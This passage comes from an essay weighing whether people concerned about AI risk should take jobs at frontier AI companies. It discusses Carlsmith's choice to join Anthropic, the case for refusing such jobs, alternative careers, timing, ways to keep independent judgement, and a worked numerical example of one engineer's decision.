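- **His work may be beside the point.** Much of the danger comes from models that disobey their instructions, and better instructions won't fix that. He replies that even an obedient model could do great harm if the instructions are wrong.

Carlsmith says he feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without Anthropic, but notes that the comparison also depends on what all its employees would be doing instead. If the best of them would be at nonprofits or in government, that world looks better.

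One reader commented that Carlsmith's post is "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" but reaches the opposite conclusion, and suggested that he could have campaigned for a treaty instead. Carlsmith says his main doubt is whether he could do more good elsewhere, but he keeps the details private, so readers can't check the comparison that matters most to his decision.

### The case for refusing

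Some people who worry about AI would refuse any job at a frontier company, including a safety job. They argue that safety work makes models more useful and easier to sell, and gives the company a reason to tell the public that it has things under control. The company can then keep building more powerful AI without knowing how to make it safe.

They also doubt the usual reasons for joining. A newcomer who hopes to raise the alarm probably won't see the most sensitive information, and she can usually blow the whistle only once. The danger may also grow gradually, without a single event that would convince outsiders. Joining to learn the trade may be unnecessary, because anyone good enough to get hired at a frontier company can probably already do useful research elsewhere.

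The best reply to people who refuse to work for AI developers is that safety research achieves nothing unless developers use it, and someone inside has to put it into practice. Refusers answer that ordinary engineers could apply a good published method. That is plausible once a method is finished, but much safety work means finding faults in one company's own systems, which outsiders often can't see. The argument for refusing is strongest if nothing short of a halt would help, because then fixing particular faults only makes the company look safer than it is.

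Other critics would accept someone taking a job at an AI company only if she says publicly what she thinks of the race. If she believes that a joint halt would be best and that her own work is only a fallback, they think she should say so where legislators and colleagues can hear it. Otherwise nobody can tell her apart from someone who took the job for the money, and legislators who want to stop the race may wonder whether the experts would back them.

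In a stag hunt, public statements by a developer's staff could matter because they are some evidence that the developer would hold back if its rivals did. The evidence is limited because staff don't decide what the company does.

Critics of this condition object that a ban is politically unrealistic, and that an employee who calls for one may lose the influence she joined to get. The events of 2026 weaken both objections a little. More than a thousand employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, although it asked for much less than a ban. Samuel Marks and Evan Hubinger said publicly that AI could kill everyone and kept their jobs, and Carlsmith said so before he started his. But all three worked at Anthropic, and OpenAI employees have more reason to keep quiet after the dismissals there. Before accepting an offer, an applicant could ask what the company's staff may say in public.

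### If fast progress is good

Someone who thinks fast AI progress is good faces no dilemma about helping to speed it up. The founders of Mechanize take this view because they hope for earlier medical cures. If they are right, capabilities work does good, and an engineer need only ask where she would be most useful. She adds less if she is replaceable, because most of the benefit would then have come without her.

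How much risk is acceptable on this view depends on whose lives count. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7 per cent of everyone alive. Suppose powerful AI would prevent all those deaths, and only people now living matter. A year's delay would then be worth it if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If future generations matter too, a much smaller cut would be enough. The threshold also drops if AI would prevent only some of the deaths, or if doctors would find many of the cures without it.

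People who agree that AI will bring enormous benefits can still disagree about the job, because they disagree about how much safer a year of delay would make AI. Carlsmith thinks that even a completely selfish person would probably want to delay superintelligence for at least a few years. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% would not, since no delay could reduce it by 0.7 percentage points.

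### What each kind of work could change

An applicant's alternatives matter as much as the company's offer. The main ones work in different ways:

| Work | How it could help | What it depends on | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work inside | Finds and fixes faults before release | Managers who act on findings | Managers use it to justify going faster |
| Organising inside | Staff win better rules or refuse a project together | Trust, and skills that are hard to replace | Dismissals, or a rival takes over the project |
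| Government | Officials set rules for every company | Political support and technical staff | Politicians block the rules, or nobody can enforce them |
| Outside research and evaluation | Gives rivals and regulators facts they can trust | Access to models and freedom to publish | Companies limit access or redact findings |
| Law and journalism | Makes bad conduct expensive | Sources, documents and usable laws | Secrecy, or cases that move too slowly |
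| Donating from a neutral job | Pays for other people's work | Groups that lack money more than people | The money goes to weak projects |
| Work unrelated to AI | Does good elsewhere without adding to the race | How valuable that work is | The worker's skills might have mattered more in AI |

**Organising** is risky as a sole reason to join. 80,000 Hours treats influence over a company's culture as a bonus for people who would do good in the job anyway. It thinks colleagues listen more to critics who excel at their work, and warns that arguing badly for caution can make caution look foolish. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* urges people already inside to act quickly, because their influence may soon disappear. It reports that OpenAI employees who questioned the company's political activities got clarifications and commitments.

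People can also use what they learned at a company after they leave. Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI, became chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute. Her move is encouraging for anyone who joins a company to gain career capital, but 80,000 Hours chose the example for that reason, and it doesn't show how many others planned to move into government and never did.

**Government** is the only option on the list that can directly bind companies that don't want to slow down, so it is especially attractive if Karnofsky is right about the rivals. A technically skilled person may also be hardest to replace there, because few new AI PhDs go into government.

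Outside evaluators have more useful work than they can do. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd says METR told him it had about thirty excellent projects but enough staff for only one or two in the next quarter. Todd concludes that donors can help, because money would let METR hire better staff and run larger experiments. But a donation of $25,000 a year covers only a tenth of a $250,000 salary, so a donor who could do the job herself would probably help much more by changing careers. Todd agrees that a career change usually has a bigger effect than a donation.

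Lawyers and journalists have already changed what AI companies do. OpenAI's former staff saw this when they appealed to two attorneys general and when Vox published the company's exit terms. Todd thinks the field is especially short of people who can explain the issue to the public and people who can run organisations, such as accountants and managers. An assistant or recruiter at an AI company could therefore move to a safety nonprofit without learning to do research.

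**Work unrelated to AI** is a reasonable choice for someone who has no good opening in the field or could do more for another cause. Todd still recommends work on preventing pandemics, for example, which needs engineers and people who can build companies. Someone who takes this path can also vote, donate and write to legislators about AI in her spare time.

### When to move

The right time to move depends partly on how soon AI can do AI research by itself. Todd describes three possibilities. It could happen within a couple of years, with AGI following between 2028 and 2030. It could take until the early 2030s because of a chip shortage or other obstacles. Or progress could stall for decades.

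Some people argue for planning as if advanced AI were certain to arrive soon, because fewer people are prepared for that and each of them matters more. Todd thinks this is a mistake for many young people. Someone who spends ten years rising through a government might be able to do ten or a hundred times as much as a new graduate, so a young person may do more good by preparing for a later date, even at the risk of being too late.

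Whether to prepare first or start work now depends on how much preparation would add and on p, the chance that the decisive period comes before the preparation is finished. A student who starts work now can do 1 unit of good in that period. If she prepares first, she can do 10 units if she finishes in time and none if she doesn't, an average of 10 × (1 − p). Preparing is better as long as p is below 90 per cent. An experienced official who could raise her effect only from 10 units to 12 should prepare only if p is below about 17 per cent.

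If the same amount of good counts three times as much in the early scenario, because so few people are ready for it, the thresholds drop to 75 per cent for the student and about 6 per cent for the official. The student should usually still prepare, and the official should nearly always act now. These thresholds rest on the assumption that the student learns nothing useful by starting work, which is too pessimistic because a job in the field can be the best preparation for a better one.

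Todd says some people have moved into the field within three months. He suggests taking a crash course on the main risks, then asking people at organisations you might join what would make you a strong candidate in three months. After that he recommends applying widely and finishing one project that shows what you can do. He acknowledges that many of these jobs are very competitive. Someone who gets no offers can spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere and then try again.

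Todd also wants AI companies to pause for a year or two if AI starts rapidly improving itself, but doubts they would without political pressure. He thinks anyone can help build that pressure, whatever their job.

### Staying independent

A company may change the people who join it hoping to change it, as Zarkesh thinks Anthropic changed him. A bargaining experiment by the economist Linda Babcock and colleagues in the 1990s is more systematic evidence that a role can shape judgement. Pairs of students tried to negotiate a settlement in the same lawsuit. When they learned which side they were on before reading the evidence, 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent when they learned it afterwards. Knowing their side seems to have affected how they read the evidence.

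The students had their roles for an afternoon, but an AI engineer may have hers for years, along with shares worth millions. The experiment suggests she should decide before joining what would count as bad conduct. Carlsmith had the advantage of having published his main views on AI risk years earlier, so anyone can compare them with what he writes now.

A person's job may change as well as her views. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who applied for work on catastrophic risks. Someone who accepts one of those roles may end up doing capabilities work without having decided to.

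Independence depends partly on whether other people believe you are independent. Governments and evaluators may hesitate to hire a former employee who still owns shares in the company she would have to judge. Carlsmith agreed terms with Anthropic in advance to protect his freedom to write. He needs its approval only for writing about his work there, and he would treat losing the freedom to write about other subjects as a strong reason to leave. He admits that informal pressure could still restrict him.

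People also overrate their influence, as most participants in the mouse experiment did. A safety researcher has a further reason to overrate hers, because a high estimate justifies a well-paid job. She can check her estimate by asking what would have happened if she had been on holiday when she had her last few successes. If colleagues would have fixed the same faults a week later, her work brought the fixes forward by a week.

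Several safeguards can help:

- **Write exit conditions before starting.** "I'll leave if the company becomes irresponsible" is too easy to reinterpret. "I'll leave if I spend more than a quarter of my time on capabilities work" is harder to explain away.
- **Keep enough savings to quit.** Carlsmith tries to live so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic, and could also afford for its shares to lose their value.
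- **Stay close to people outside.** 80,000 Hours warns against having only friends whose incomes depend on the company's success.
- **Choose advisers who have nothing to gain.** At least one should be someone who would have refused the job.

None of these can force anyone to leave. They mainly make it harder to stay without noticing that the original reasons no longer apply.

### One decision under two views of the race

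An engineer who has spent eight years in computer security at a bank might have four options. A frontier company has offered her two jobs, one making training cheaper and the other monitoring its AI agents for dangerous behaviour. An evaluation nonprofit has also offered her a job. She could instead stay at the bank and give the nonprofit $50,000 a year.

She scores each option by how much a year of her work would reduce the chance of a catastrophe, and one unit is one in a million. All the numbers are guesses, and they allow for what a replacement would have done:

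- The monitoring job would be worth 6 units if managers acted on every warning. She expects them to act on half, which makes it 3.
- The nonprofit job is worth 1 unit through the faults she finds.
- A $50,000 donation pays for a fifth of an evaluator.

On the first view, rivals will build the same dangerous AI on the same date whatever her company does, and no agreement is possible.

On the second view, the race can be slowed, and a year's delay would cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is 10,000 units, or about 1.1 units for each hour of delay. The training job would bring dangerous AI forward by two hours. The monitoring job would bring it forward by half an hour, because safer agents sell better. Good evaluations also make an agreement between companies easier to check. She guesses that a year of her work at the nonprofit would raise the chance of a two-year slowdown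 by one in ten thousand, which is worth another 2 units.

| | The race is fixed | The race can be slowed |
|---|---|---|
| Making training cheaper | 0 | −2.3 |
| Monitoring agents | 3 | 2.4 |
| Evaluation nonprofit | 1 | 3 |
| Bank job and donation | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The monitoring job is better if the race can't be slowed, and the nonprofit is better if it can. Speeding up the company barely affects this choice, since it lowers the monitoring job's value by only 0.6 units. The choice depends much more on the assumption that outside evaluation can help bring about an agreement. If a year of her evaluation work raised the chance of an agreement by less than about one in 14,000, the monitoring job would be better on both views.

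The answer also depends on how often her managers would act on warnings. Whether or not the race can be slowed, the nonprofit is the better choice if they would act on fewer than about 17 per cent, and the monitoring job is better if they would act on more than about 60 per cent. Her view of the race affects the choice only between those two figures, so she may learn more by investigating the managers than by reading more about the race.

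Her pay could change the result. The company would pay her about $500,000 a year more than the nonprofit, counting shares. If she gave away half of that, she could fund another evaluator, and the monitoring job would be the better choice on both views. But the donation would help only if the nonprofit could find another evaluator as good as she is. When she asks, the nonprofit tells her that it has the money but can't find the people.

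She then asks two former members of the monitoring team what happened to their warnings. They remember managers acting on about half. She can't decide between the two views of the race, so she gives them equal weight. She calculates 2.7 units for the monitoring job and 2 for the nonprofit, so she takes the monitoring job.

With those weights, the nonprofit would be the better choice if managers acted on fewer than about two in five warnings. She decides to leave if that happens, writes this down and gives copies to two friends, one of whom thinks she shouldn't have joined. She also limits her spending to what the nonprofit would have paid her.

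After a year, managers have acted on three of the team's ten serious warnings. That could be bad luck, because even managers who act on half of all warnings would do this badly about one year in six. She also has a new manager who seems better, and more of her shares vest next month. But she had agreed with two friends that she would leave if the company failed the test, unless both of them told her to stay. Only one does, so she calls the nonprofit, which still hasn't filled the job.
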